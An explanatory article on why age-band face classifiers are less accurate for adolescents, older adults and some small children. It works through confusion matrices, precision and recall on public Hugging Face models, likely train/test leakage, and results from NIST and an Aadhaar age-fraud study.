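# Why age-band image classifiers are less accurate for some ages than others

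## What does an age-band classifier do, and how is it scored?

An age-band classifier is a program that takes a photograph of a face and assigns the person to a range of ages, called an age band, such as 13 to 20 or 45 to 64. The designers choose the bands before they train the program, and it can assign people only to those bands. Social scientists and marketing firms use such programs to describe the people in large collections of photographs, and some online services use similar programs to check whether a visitor is old enough to enter.

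A classifier can be right about most faces and still misclassify many people in particular age bands. Those people are often adolescents or middle-aged, and the classifier usually puts them in the band directly below or above the correct one. Which bands have the highest error depends partly on where the designers set the boundaries and partly on which measure of error the reader uses.

### From photograph to band

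In a snapshot of a 16-year-old at a party, a face detector, usually a separate program, first finds the rectangle that holds the face. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) used a detector from the open-source library dlib for this step in *FairFace*, the paper that introduced a large public face dataset.

Software then crops and aligns the face. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Age and Gender Estimation from Face and Ocular Smartphone Images*, located landmarks on each face, rotated the picture until the eyes were level, and scaled it so that the eyes were about 105 pixels apart. They cut out a 224-by-224-pixel square and shrank it to 113 by 113. Every face then has roughly the same size and position, which reduces irrelevant variation in the input to the next stage.

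That next stage is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose millions of adjustable numbers come from training on labelled faces. Kärkkäinen and Joo used ResNet-34, a standard image network with 34 layers. The network produces one raw score z for each band, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(band k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

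where K is the number of bands. The band with the highest probability wins. For the 16-year-old, a five-band classifier might return 0.03 for ages 0 to 12, 0.45 for 13 to 20, 0.49 for 21 to 44, 0.02 for 45 to 64 and 0.01 for 65 and over. The answer is then "21 to 44", and the near tie disappears from view unless someone keeps the probabilities. The model that Kärkkäinen and Joo released does keep them: its output file holds a confidence score for every band.

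Some recent systems choose the band with a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text. In *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) numbered the bands and prompted such models to answer with a single digit. The models' inner layers carried much more information about age than the digits did, so Li and colleagues trained a small add-on that uses information from those layers to adjust the digits' scores before the model writes one.

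Other systems estimate an age in years. *Periocular Soft Biometrics* (Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and Bigun, 2026), a survey of what software can infer from the region around the eyes, treats years and bands as the two standard forms of the task, each with its own measures. MiVOLO, a specialised system described and improved in *Beyond Specialization* (Kuprashevich, Alekseenko and Tolstykh, 2024), estimates age in years from a crop of the face and a crop of the body. Such estimates can then be sorted into bands. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), a study of computer-generated faces, scores age software this way, counting an estimate as correct if it falls in the same band as the correct age. A band cannot be converted back into a specific age, because "21 to 44" includes both 23 and 43.

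### The band schemes and where the faces come from

Three schemes recur in the literature and in public models.

| Scheme | Bands, in years | Ages with no band |
|---|---|---|
| Adience (8 bands) | four up to age 20 (0–2, 4–6, 8–13, 15–20) and four above it (25–32, 38–43, 48–53, 60+) | 3, 7, 14, 21–24, 33–37, 44–47, 54–59 |
| FairFace (9 bands) | 0–2, 3–9, then six ten-year bands from 10–19 up to 60–69, and 70+ | none |
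| Recent public models (5 bands) | 0–12, 13–20, 21–44, 45–64, 65+ | none |

On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, *MetaCLIP-2-Age-Range-Estimator* and prithivMLmods's *open age detection* both use the five-band scheme. Its bands are wide and uneven. The 21 to 44 band covers 24 years, while the 13 to 20 band covers eight. Adience leaves gaps between its bands, which makes some confusions between neighbouring bands less likely.

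Which ages are grouped together depends on the scheme. A 16-year-old shares a band with 20-year-olds in Adience but with 10-year-olds in FairFace, and a 35-year-old has no band in Adience. Researchers also redraw bands to suit a purpose. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) merges FairFace's nine bands into five (0–9, 10–19, 20–39, 40–59, 60+) meant to reflect different social and economic roles.

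Most of the photographs come from the internet. Adience has 26,580 images of 2,284 people, taken from Flickr albums. FairFace has 108,501 faces, most of them also from Flickr, with some from Twitter and online newspapers. IMDB-WIKI has about half a million faces from the film database IMDB and from Wikipedia, so it mostly shows public figures. MORPH, by contrast, has about 55,000 controlled, mugshot-style pictures, with exact ages from 16 to 77.

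A classifier's score depends on which kind of age the labels record. A person's true age is calculated from their date of birth, while their apparent age is how old people think they look in a photograph. FairFace records apparent age. Kärkkäinen and Joo showed each face to three paid online workers and accepted an age band if at least two chose it. If all three chose different bands, the researchers asked three more workers, and discarded the picture if those also disagreed. They then trained a model on the labels and rechecked by hand the faces where the model's prediction differed from the label. In the 2021 version of their paper, they name the annotators' subjectivity as a potential drawback. A high score on such data shows that the classifier agrees with people's judgments of age, which can differ from true age.

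Kuprashevich and colleagues had the same problem with LAGENDA, a test set whose ages come from a weighted vote of human annotators. As a check, they collected 104 difficult photographs from social networks, mostly of people whose real ages they knew.

### Counting hits and misses

The table below, called a confusion matrix, shows invented results for a classifier that sorts 100 faces into three age bands. Each row holds the people who belong to a band, and each column holds the people the classifier put in that band.

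| Correct band | Put in 0–12 | Put in 13–20 | Put in 21+ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | 17 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| 13–20 | 2 | 12 | 6 | 20 |
| 21+ | 1 | 2 | 57 | 60 |
| Total | 20 | 16 | 64 | 100 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right holds the correct answers, which total 17 + 12 + 57 = 86. Overall accuracy, also called exact accuracy, is therefore 86%. Each row total is that band's support, the number of test images whose correct label is that band. Here the supports are 20, 20 and 60.

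Recall is the share of a band's members whom the classifier puts in that band. It put 12 of the 20 people aged 13 to 20 in the correct band, so recall for that band is 12/20 = 60%. Precision is the share of people put in a band who belong there. The classifier put 16 people in the 13 to 20 band, and 12 of them belonged there, so precision is 12/16 = 75%. A band can have high precision and low recall if the classifier rarely uses it but is usually right when it does.

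F1 combines the two in one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which lies closer to the lower of them. For the 13-to-20 band it is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35, or 66.7%. The same arithmetic for the other bands fills in the rest of the report:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 20 |
| 13–20 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% | 20 |
| 21+ | 89.1% | 95.0% | 91.9% | 60 |
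| Macro average | 83.0% | 80.0% | 81.2% | 100 |
| Weighted average | 85.4% | 86.0% | 85.5% | 100 |

A macro average counts every band equally, whatever its support. For recall that is (85 + 60 + 95) / 3 = 80%. A weighted average counts each band in proportion to its support, so the 60 adults count three times as much as the 20 adolescents. Weighted recall is therefore 0.2 × 85 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.6 × 95 = 86%. This always equals overall accuracy, because each band's recall multiplied by its support is the number of correct answers in that band. The public five-band models come with reports in this layout.

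Unlike these measures, one-off accuracy takes rough account of how far off a wrong answer was, because it also accepts a neighbouring band as correct. It is 98% in the invented matrix, where the only two failures are a child classified as an adult and an adult classified as a child. The measure is very lenient with so few bands, since a face from the middle band cannot fail it. It is more informative with Adience's eight bands.

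The usual method of training ignores distance too. Its penalty for each face is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct band, so it doesn't matter how the network spread the rest over the other bands. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues added a second penalty, which grows with the square of the number of bands between each wrong answer and the right one. With this penalty, their largest network made fewer large errors and about as many small ones on frontal faces from Adience. Its one-off accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.2%, while its exact accuracy fell from 56.8% to 56.6%.

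### Errors in years

The standard measure for systems that estimate age in years is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average difference in years between estimated and correct age, regardless of direction. Bias is the average of estimated age minus correct age, so it is positive when the system overestimates age on average.

Suppose a system estimates the ages of three people, who are 10, 16 and 50, as 13, 19 and 44. The errors are +3, +3 and −6 years. The MAE is (3 + 3 + 6) / 3 = 4 years, but the bias is zero because the two overestimates cancel the underestimate. A system can therefore have a bias near zero over a whole test set even if it overestimates the ages of young people and underestimates those of older people.

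On LAGENDA, the improved MiVOLO had an MAE of 3.65 years, and 74.48% of its estimates fell within five years of the label. Kuprashevich and colleagues report that it chose the correct age band for 69.43% of faces on Adience and 62.28% on FairFace. The two datasets differ in their photographs as well as their bands, so the gap has no single explanation, but it is a reason not to compare accuracy figures from different schemes.

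Some papers apply MAE to bands by numbering the bands and averaging how many bands each prediction is off. In the invented matrix, 12 faces are one band off and two faces are two bands off, which gives (12 × 1 + 2 × 2) / 100 = 0.16 bands. The unit is easy to overlook, and this figure can look small next to an error in years.

### From 2015 to the present

Levi and Hassner (2015), in *Age and Gender Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, classified age with a convolutional network, a kind of network that had already transformed face recognition. Convolutional networks learn visual features from examples, whereas earlier systems used features that researchers designed by hand. Levi and Hassner kept their network simple so that it could learn from a limited number of images. On Adience, it reached 50.7% exact accuracy and 84.7% one-off accuracy, compared with 45.1% and 79.5% for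 the hand-designed method published with the dataset a year earlier.

The classifier chose the right band, out of eight, for about half the faces. By Li and colleagues' image counts, a program that always answered "25 to 32" would score 29%. Most of the errors were off by only one band. The classifier put 34% of all faces in a neighbouring band and about 15% further away.

In 2026, Li and colleagues reached a best exact accuracy of 80.9% on Adience, using its official division into five parts. Researchers train on four parts, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. The average error was 0.233 bands. The 19.1% of faces that were misclassified were each off by at least one band, which accounts for 0.191 of that average. The remaining 0.042 comes from faces that were off by more than one band. Each of those adds at least one extra band of error, so at most 4.2% of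 faces were two or more bands off, and one-off accuracy was at least 95.8%.

Some papers report higher exact accuracy. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues compiled a comparison of published results, but they caution against reading it as a ranking. The highest figure, 91.75%, comes from a 2021 paper by Benkaddour. That test merged the eight bands into six, and some of the same people appeared in both the training and test images, so the network may have recognised faces from its training. The second highest is 84.91%, which Singh and Singh reported in 2024 for a much larger network. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues' own best was 57.6%, on a subset of 11,299 frontal faces and with a stricter separation of people between training and validation.

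## What do precision and recall show that overall accuracy hides?

Overall accuracy weights each age band by how many test examples it has, so a classifier can score well on an unbalanced test set by getting the largest band right and doing badly on the rest. Per-band precision and recall show when this happens. From a published table of them, readers can usually also work out how many people the classifier misplaced and, in part, which bands it put them in.

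### Ninety per cent accuracy from a single answer

Haffar, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2023), in *Multi-Task Faces (MTF) Data Set*, describe an extreme case with only two age bands. They collected pictures of celebrities, counted people aged 18 to 49 as "young" and people aged 50 or over as "old", and checked the pictures by hand. They had picked equal numbers of young and old celebrities, but 89.94% of the pictures they kept after checking were of young people. Older celebrities publish fewer photographs, and many pictures of them were taken when they were younger.

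They then trained several networks on the result. MobileNetV3, a small network designed for simple devices, reached 90.01% accuracy when trained from scratch, but its recall averaged 50.00% over the two bands and its precision averaged 44.97%.

A program would get those figures by answering "young" every time. It would find all the young people (recall 100%) and none of the old ones (recall 0%), for an average recall of 50%. Its precision for "young" would equal the share of young people in the test set, about 90%. Its precision for "old" counts as zero because it never gives that answer, so its average precision is 45%. In a separate test with four racial groups, the same network had an average recall of exactly 25%, and Haffar and colleagues conclude that it put every image in one group.

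AlexNet, an older and larger network, looks slightly better, with 90.50% accuracy and 53.48% average recall. The test set had 1,252 images, about 126 of them of old people. Those totals and the published averages imply that AlexNet recognised nine of the 126. The best network in the study was a ConvNeXT first trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs. It reached 97.60% accuracy and, by the same calculation, recognised 105 of the 126. Its accuracy was seven percentage points higher than AlexNet's, but its recall for old people was 83%, compared with AlexNet's 7%. It still missed one old person in six, compared with fewer than one young person in a hundred.

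An accuracy figure means little without the share of images in the largest age band for comparison, because a program can match that share by always guessing that band.

### Where 528 teenagers went

*Age-Classification-SigLIP2*, published by prithivMLmods in March 2025, provides a less extreme and more typical example, with five age bands. The developer took SigLIP 2, a Google network for images and text, and trained it further on faces. The resulting classifier was 91.1% accurate on 19,016 images, well above the 52.6% it would have scored by always answering "21 to 44".

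In the table below, the precision, recall and support come from the report. The last three columns follow from them.

| Band | Precision | Recall | Support | Correct | Missed | Others put here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | 97.4% | 95.6% | 2,193 | 2,097 | 96 | 55 |
| 13–20 | 86.8% | 70.3% | 1,779 | 1,251 | 528 | 191 |
| 21–44 | 90.5% | 97.7% | 9,999 | 9,768 | 231 | 1,022 |
| 45–64 | 90.6% | 83.2% | 3,785 | 3,148 | 637 | 327 |
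| 65+ | 91.4% | 84.0% | 1,260 | 1,058 | 202 | 99 |
| All | | | 19,016 | 17,322 | 1,694 | 1,694 |

For teenagers, multiplying recall by support gives 0.7032 × 1,779 = 1,251 correct answers, so the classifier missed the other 528. Dividing the correct answers by precision gives the number of people it labeled as teenagers, 1,251 / 0.8675 = 1,442, of whom 191 belonged in other age bands. As a check, the last two columns must have the same total, because every person missed in one band is wrongly placed in another. Both total 1,694.

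The classifier missed three in ten teenagers, but overall accuracy barely reflects this. Teenagers make up 9% of the images and 31% of the errors. Even if the classifier had missed every teenager, its accuracy would still have been 84.5%. Overall accuracy depends mostly on the 21 to 44 band, and on people outside that band the classifier was right 83.8% of the time. The macro average of recall, 86.2%, is closer to the accuracy a person in an unknown band could expect.

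The counts also show the direction of most of these errors. The classifier wrongly labelled only 55 people of any age as children. Even if all 55 were teenagers, it labelled at least 473 of the 528 missed teenagers as 21 or older. It put at most 99 of the 637 missed people aged 45 to 64 in the 65+ band, so it labelled at least 538 of them as younger than 45.

The classifier presumably put most of both groups in the 21 to 44 band, where it wrongly placed 1,022 people, or 60% of all the errors. The table's totals can't quite prove this, because a few hundred of the teenagers could be in the 45 to 64 band instead, but that seems very unlikely for a classifier this good.

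Precision alone would make this classifier's errors on teenagers look much less serious. When it labels someone a teenager, it is right 87% of the time, but it uses that label too rarely. It would count 1,442 teenagers in these photographs instead of 1,779, a shortfall of 19%, and 8% too many people aged 21 to 44.

### One band's misses are another band's false arrivals

A balanced test set removes the effect of band size, so overall accuracy and the macro average are nearly the same, but a classifier can still be more accurate for some bands than others. dima806's *faces age detection* reports 90.3% accuracy for a three-band classifier tested on 1,080 or 1,081 images per band.

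| Band | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOUNG | 95.8% | 85.1% | 90.2% |
| MIDDLE | 81.6% | 92.5% | 86.7% |
| OLD | 95.4% | 93.3% | 94.3% |

The same arithmetic as before gives 161 missed YOUNG faces, 81 missed MIDDLE faces and 72 missed OLD faces. It also gives 225 faces that were wrongly in MIDDLE, 40 in YOUNG and 49 in OLD. With only three bands, those totals come close to fixing the whole confusion matrix. Let x be the number of YOUNG faces that the classifier put in OLD:

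- The rest of the missed YOUNG faces, 161 − x, went to MIDDLE.
- MIDDLE took in 225 wrong faces altogether, so 225 − (161 − x) = 64 + x of them came from OLD.
- Of the 72 missed OLD faces, that leaves 8 − x for YOUNG.

No count can be negative, so x lies between 0 and 8, and every cell of the matrix is known to within eight faces.

| Correct band | Put in YOUNG | Put in MIDDLE | Put in OLD | Total |
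|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOUNG | 920 | 153–161 | 0–8 | 1,081 |
| MIDDLE | 32–40 | 999 | 41–49 | 1,080 |
| OLD | 0–8 | 64–72 | 1,009 | 1,081 |

The classifier labeled at least 153 of the 161 misclassified YOUNG faces as MIDDLE, and at least 64 of the 72 misclassified OLD faces. It mistook YOUNG for OLD or OLD for YOUNG in only eight of 3,242 faces.

This classifier has its lowest recall on YOUNG and its lowest precision on MIDDLE. Much of this comes from the same mistakes, since each of those 153 or more YOUNG faces labelled MIDDLE lowers both the recall of YOUNG and the precision of MIDDLE. MIDDLE has the lowest F1, even though its recall is almost as high as that of OLD.

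Narrower bands can produce a much more uneven split. *facial age image detection*, another model on Hugging Face, has single-year bands for small children. For four-year-olds its precision is 84% and its recall is 14%. For five-year-olds its precision is 57% and its recall is 96%. The classifier labelled 76 images "4" and 750 images "5", although the test set had 445 images of each age. Its high recall for five-year-olds comes mostly from labelling nearly everyone of about that age "5", so it is little evidence that the classifier can recognise a five-year-old.

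Overall accuracy can also hide that a classifier predicts an age band too rarely. dima806 also trained a classifier on FairFace's nine bands, and it was 58.9% accurate on 10,000 images. For people over 70, its precision is 69%, the third highest of the nine bands, but its recall is 18%. The images included 111 people over 70, but the classifier predicted that band only 29 times and was right 20 times. If it had got those 20 wrong too, its overall accuracy would have fallen by 0.2 percentage points.

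### The same classifier in a different crowd

Recall for a band depends only on the people in that band, so adding more people from other bands leaves it alone. Precision depends on everybody. Write s_j for the share of the crowd that belongs to band j, and r_jk for the share of band j's members whom the classifier puts in band k. Then

precision of band k = s_k × r_kk / (s_1 × r_1k + s_2 × r_2k + … + s_K × r_Kk)

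If a neighbouring age band gains more faces, the classifier mislabels more of them as belonging to the band being measured. That band's precision falls, even though the classifier labels each face exactly as before.

The three-band matrix shows how large the effect can be. Its test set was split equally among the three bands, but few real crowds are. *Hands on with Deep Learning*, Shaikh's tutorial for a contest on guessing the ages of Indian film actors, gives the mix in the contest's training images as 34% YOUNG, 54% MIDDLE and 12% OLD. The table applies dima806's error rates to that mix and to an invented crowd that is 90% YOUNG, 8% MIDDLE and 2% OLD. The ranges come from the eight faces that the matrix leaves undetermined.

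| | Equal thirds | Actors' mix | Mostly young crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, YOUNG | 95.8% | 93–94% | over 99% |
| Precision, MIDDLE | 81.6% | 90% | 35–37% |
| Precision, OLD | 95.4% | 82–83% | 66–84% |
| Overall accuracy | 90.3% | 90.1% | 85.9% |

With the actors' mix, OLD replaces MIDDLE as the band with the lowest precision, while overall accuracy hardly changes. In the mostly young crowd, nearly two out of three people the classifier labels MIDDLE belong to another band. Recall is 85.1% for YOUNG, 92.5% for MIDDLE and 93.3% for OLD in all three columns.

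This calculation assumes that the YOUNG people in the new crowd resemble the YOUNG people in the test, and likewise for the other bands. That assumption can easily be wrong. If YOUNG runs up to 30, a crowd of 29-year-olds will probably produce more misses, and therefore lower recall, than a school class.

The same errors distort group totals. Applied to the actors' mix, the classifier would report about 30.5% YOUNG, 56% MIDDLE and 13.5% OLD, overstating the oldest band by roughly an eighth. Someone who knows the error rates can work back from the reported shares to the real ones. TimmaJ's 2026 set of models, *Age, Gender and Race Prediction from Faces*, includes confusion matrices for this purpose. In TimmaJ's example, which concerns race, the correction lowered the share of white people in a collection of real advertisements from 64.9% to 61.6%. The census figure used for comparison was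 60.9%, so most of the apparent over-representation was classifier error.

The method corrects totals but cannot identify which individuals the classifier misclassified. It also needs the full confusion matrix, which for five bands includes 20 kinds of mistake. A table of precision, recall and support gives only the totals for each band, not the count of each kind of mistake, so a reader of the *Age-Classification-SigLIP2* report could not make the correction.

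### Were the test photographs new to the classifier?

The published figures indicate how well a classifier will do on new faces only if it was tested on held-out images, meaning images not used in training. Developers of public models often don't say whether their test images were held out.

In May 2025 prithivMLmods published *open-age-detection*, which uses 512-pixel images instead of the March model's 224-pixel ones. Its report lists the same number of images for each age band as the March report, so the two almost certainly cover the same photographs. Accuracy rose to 96.9%.

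| Band | Recall, March | Recall, May | Missed, March | Missed, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | 95.6% | 98.6% | 96 | 31 |
| 13–20 | 70.3% | 87.1% | 528 | 229 |
| 21–44 | 97.7% | 98.8% | 231 | 116 |
| 45–64 | 83.2% | 95.4% | 637 | 175 |
| 65+ | 84.0% | 97.1% | 202 | 37 |
| All | 91.1% | 96.9% | 1,694 | 588 |

Every band improved, and teenagers gained the most percentage points of recall. But teenagers' share of all errors rose from 31% to 39%, because the number of missed teenagers fell by 57% while errors across all bands fell by 65%. Of the 229 teenagers still missed, at least 191 were classified as 21 or older.

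It is doubtful how much of this would carry over to new faces, because the model may have been scored on the same images it was trained on. Its public files include copies that prithivMLmods saved during training, after 595, 1,190 and 1,785 steps, with each step using one batch of images. The developer's own tutorial, *Fine-Tuning SigLIP 2 for Single Label Image Classification* (2025), uses batches of 32, and its main script saves a copy after each full pass over the training images. With those settings, a pass over 19,016 images takes 595 steps, so the training set was almost exactly as large as the set in the report. The tutorial also includes a script for datasets without a separate test set, which trains the model on the whole dataset and then scores it on the same images.

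The evidence is circumstantial, but the May report probably measures the model's performance on its own training images, and the March report probably does too, at least in part. The tutorial's other script keeps 40% of the images for testing, which would be about 7,600 if the whole collection had 19,016.

A third prithivMLmods model, *facial-age-detection*, fits the pattern. It sorts faces into eight age bands and has an accuracy of 82.2% on 9,165 images, but its recall is lowest for ages 56 to 65 (66.5%) and 31 to 40 (66.8%). The developer's *Face-Age-10K Dataset* has the same eight bands, and its description lists 9,165 images, all for training.

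A network can partly memorise its training images, so accuracy on new faces is probably lower than these figures, and some of the gain between March and May may come from more memorisation. This makes the weak bands look worse. If the March model trained on all 19,016 images, it misclassified 30% of the teenagers even after training on their labelled photographs.

The difficulty with dima806's three-band report is that the developer probably duplicated images before setting aside the test set. The description does not name the dataset, but the numbers match the actors contest. *Age Detection Of Actors*, by srivathsant, lists 19,906 labelled images, which by Shaikh's percentages are 10,804 MIDDLE, 6,706 YOUNG and 2,396 OLD. If the developer repeated images in the two smaller bands until each had 10,804, the total would be 32,412, and a tenth of that is 3,242, the number of test images in the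 report. The other nine tenths would take 912 batches of 32, and dima806's files include a copy of the model saved at step 912.

If that is what happened, copies of the same picture could be in both the training and test sets. With random copying, about 99% of the OLD test images would have had an identical copy in the training set, compared with roughly 60% of the YOUNG ones and none of the MIDDLE ones, apart from any duplicates already in the data. The 93.3% recall for OLD would then largely measure memorization, while the 92.5% for MIDDLE would be a fairer measurement. The report's ranking of the bands is therefore less certain than its use of four decimal places implies.

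Even after duplicate pictures are removed, the same person can appear in both the training and test sets. The actors' faces come from the *Indian Movie Face Database*, for which Setty, Husain and colleagues took 34,512 faces of just 100 actors from about 103 films. A random split puts the same actors, often in the same films, into both sets. Haffar and colleagues deliberately put each of their 240 celebrities in both sets, because they used the same split to test face recognition. A network could do well on either dataset partly by learning which individuals are old. TimmaJ warns that the 2026 models' scores on held-out images are mildly optimistic, because the same images were used to choose the best version of each model, and that some people may appear in both the training and held-out images.

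### Whose idea of age do the labels record?

prithivMLmods does not state who assigned the 19,016 labels or how, so the 528 missed teenagers may have been 13 to 20 by true age or only by apparent age.

The film data are better documented. Setty and colleagues assigned the age bands by hand and checked them against facts about the actors and the films' release dates, which brings the labels close to true age. Mistakes evidently remain in the contest version. *Age Detection from Huma Faces*, a project on Intel's DevMesh site, lists badly mislabelled images and black-and-white frames as problems. Black-and-white frames can lead a network to associate old films with old faces.

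The same documentation defines the database's "young" as ages 13 to 30, "middle" as 31 to 50 and "old" as above 50. If dima806's labels follow those definitions, the 161 missed YOUNG faces include people in their late twenties whom the classifier took for 31 or older, and the report does not separate them from the adolescents. The classifier's MIDDLE band would also overlap the five-band models' 45 to 64 band only at ages 45 to 50.

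## Which age bands are hardest?

Which band is hardest depends on the measure. Error in years is often largest for people over 45 or over 65. In the common five-band scheme, classifiers put adolescents in the right band least often, although their estimated ages can be off by fewer years. The evidence on children under five conflicts. In 2026, one research team found them the easiest to judge, and another found them among the hardest.

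### Error in years on Indian identity photographs

Aadhaar, India's national identity system, holds about 1.5 billion identities, each with a photograph and a declared date of birth. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (Athar, Koner and colleagues, 2026) describes SwinAge, a network that estimates age from the photograph so that staff can review records where the estimate doesn't match the declared date of birth. Five of the paper's seven authors work for the agency that runs Aadhaar, and the team had 1.75 million photographs of 716,846 people to work with.

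They started from SwinFace, an existing face-analysis network, kept about four fifths of its parameters fixed, and trained the rest on 1,451,294 photographs. The network outputs a single age in years. They tested it on 283,515 photographs of 192,096 people, none of whom appeared in training, and balanced the test set by age so that no age range would dominate the average.

The mean absolute error (MAE) was 2.94 years overall. It was highest for people aged 45 and over, ranging from 3.75 to 4.44 years, compared with 0.75 years for children aged 0 to 5 and 2.07 years for people aged 15 to 20. About 80% of all estimates were within five years of the declared age, and 98.5% were within ten. Errors were slightly smaller for men (2.79 years) than for women (3.10 years), with the widest gap at ages 15 to 20.

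Athar and colleagues attribute the pattern to how fast faces change. Infants and toddlers change quickly, so a photograph places their age within a narrow range. After 45, faces change slowly, and genes, habits and sunlight make people of the same age look less and less alike.

The figures for the oldest people may be somewhat too high. The collection stops at age 75, and a network trained on nobody older tends to underestimate ages near that limit. Athar and colleagues acknowledge this as part of the explanation. Some of the age labels may also be wrong. SwinAge exists because some people declare a false date of birth, and a national audit found 57,394 people under 60 drawing old-age pensions. If a 55-year-old is recorded as 62, a correct estimate of 55 counts as a seven-year error. Nobody knows how many of the test records are wrong in this way.

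### Error in years with models anyone can use

In *Out of the box age estimation through facial imagery*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how well existing models judge age without further training. In February 2026 they tested 22 specialised models that anyone can download and 12 multimodal language models, including versions of Gemini, GPT-5 and Claude. They gave the language models each photograph and asked for the person's age as a single whole number. Of the 1,100 test images, 400 came from AgeDB, a collection of celebrity photographs, and 100 came from each of seven other public datasets.

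The language models had an average MAE of 5.65 years, compared with 9.88 for the specialised models. The best of them, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, reached 4.32 years. MiVOLO, at 5.10, was the only specialised model among the top 13.

Ren and colleagues then split the results into five-year age ranges, with everyone over 65 in one group. The easiest ages were 20 to 34, where the best language models were off by less than three years. The under-fives and the over-65s were hard for every model, and even the best language models were off by 5 to 10 years. Between 35 and 64, the language models were off by 4 to 6 years, while specialised models were often off by more than 10.

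Young adults may be easier to classify because they post the most pictures of themselves, so models see many of them in training but few infants and old people. To explain the language models' advantage in middle age, Ren and colleagues suggest that these models also use clothes, hair and setting, and that they may recognise a celebrity and work from the person's known biography. Ren and colleagues tested none of these explanations. If recognition explains much of the advantage, the language models should do less well on middle-aged strangers than on the film stars and public figures who fill several of the eight datasets.

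### Why the two studies disagree about small children

The studies agree that old faces are hard, but their reported errors for under-fives range from 0.75 years to between 5 and 10 years. This difference is most likely due to how the models were trained and the small number of children in the benchmark.

SwinAge was trained on a very large collection that included young children. When Athar and colleagues trained it further on UTKFace, a public dataset of everyday pictures, its error for ages 0 to 5 was 0.79 years, so its result does not depend on the plain, frontal style of identity photographs. Many of the specialised models in the benchmark, by contrast, were trained mainly on adults. One of them, an older network called DEX, was off by 5.64 years on the celebrities of IMDB-WIKI and by 10.01 years on FG-NET, which follows 82 people over time and includes many childhood photographs.

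An estimate of a baby's age also can't be much too low, because it can't fall below zero. A network that has learned what babies look like is unlikely to be off by more than a year or two. But a network trained without images of babies may predict the youngest age in its training data, which can be far too high.

Training does not explain why the best language models did badly too, since they have presumably seen a great many pictures of babies. The sample size matters here. Ren and colleagues' published error rates for people under 18 correspond to whole numbers of people if 104 of the 1,100 images showed minors, and only some of those minors were under five. The margin of error on the best models' overall averages was about 0.34 years either way. If a quarter of the minors were under five, the margin for those 26 children would be more than two years, assuming a similar spread of errors.

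A single bad picture could also distort the results for such a small group. On APPA-REAL, one of the datasets in the benchmark, SwinAge estimated an age of 65.5 for a photograph labelled as a two-year-old. Athar and colleagues attribute their worst cases on that dataset to wrong labels or face-detection mistakes. One such picture among 26 children would add 2.4 years to the group's average error.

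The benchmark's own results also make it hard to believe that errors of 5 to 10 years are typical for small children. Ten of the 12 language models had their lowest error on FG-NET, which has many childhood photographs, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview was off by only 2.36 years there. A few toddlers in other datasets, some of them mislabelled, could explain the bad estimates, but Ren and colleagues do not break the age results down by dataset.

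On current evidence, software can judge small children's ages very accurately if its developers train it to. The benchmark shows that an off-the-shelf model may not have had that training.

### What government tests find, year by year

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first tested age estimation software in 2014, on about six million images. The best program, from the German company Cognitec, came within five years of the correct age for 67% of people and had a mean absolute error of 4.3 years. NIST also reported results by age group, sex and ethnicity, and found that the best program was roughly twice as accurate as the worst.

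NIST reopened the test to developers a decade later. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) found that the lowest error on the visa photographs used in 2014 had fallen from 4.3 to 3.1 years. NIST has kept adding programs to the test, and Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* lists four new ones in May 2026. The figures below are from the August 2025 edition.

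That edition gives the error of 33 programs for each year of age from 0 to 17. The photographs come from US consulates in Mexico, and NIST notes that some are pictures of printed photographs. Each year of age has between 82,000 and 134,000 images, so chance has almost no effect on the results.

The results for the 33 programs support what Athar and colleagues reported about small children. Of these programs, 27 had their lowest childhood error between ages 0 and 5, and 27 had their highest between 13 and 17. The lowest error by any program was 0.32 years for babies under one, 0.74 at age 5, 1.06 at age 10 and 2.20 at age 17.

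Hanaoka and colleagues' tables show that some programs were less accurate on babies than on 17-year-olds, although they write that error rises almost steadily up to 17 for the most accurate program and that all the others show a similar trend. A program from Jumio was off by 18.43 years on babies and by 4.62 years on 17-year-olds. A baby's age cannot be underestimated by more than a few months, so the program must have put babies at about 18 or 19 on average. A program from ROC also had a larger error at age 0 (7.75 years) than at 17 (3.35 years). These programs resemble the benchmark's models that learned mainly from adults, though their developers' training data are not public.

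For adults the pattern is much less regular. The table gives the error in years at selected ages for six programs from three developers.

| Program | Age 0 | 5 | 10 | 17 | 25 | 35 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec 000 | 0.87 | 1.14 | 1.40 | 2.48 | 2.86 | 3.13 | 3.01 |
| Czech Technical University 001 | 0.58 | 1.71 | 2.38 | 4.53 | 4.38 | 3.84 | 4.44 |
| Czech Technical University 002 | 0.53 | 1.45 | 2.43 | 3.46 | 3.43 | 3.60 | 3.19 |
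| Czech Technical University 003 | 0.41 | 1.29 | 1.91 | 4.50 | 4.07 | 4.04 | 2.96 |
| CyberLink 000 | 5.54 | 5.53 | 5.80 | 4.43 | 3.51 | 3.89 | 4.56 |
| CyberLink 001 | 3.45 | 4.67 | 4.70 | 3.89 | 3.13 | 3.55 | 3.79 |

Between ages 25 and 45, the error rose for both CyberLink programs, fell for two of the Czech programs and hardly changed for the other two. Four of the six programs were less accurate at 17 than at 45. The third Czech program had its largest error, 4.93 years, at age 19, and was more accurate in the mid-forties than at any age from 15 to 40.

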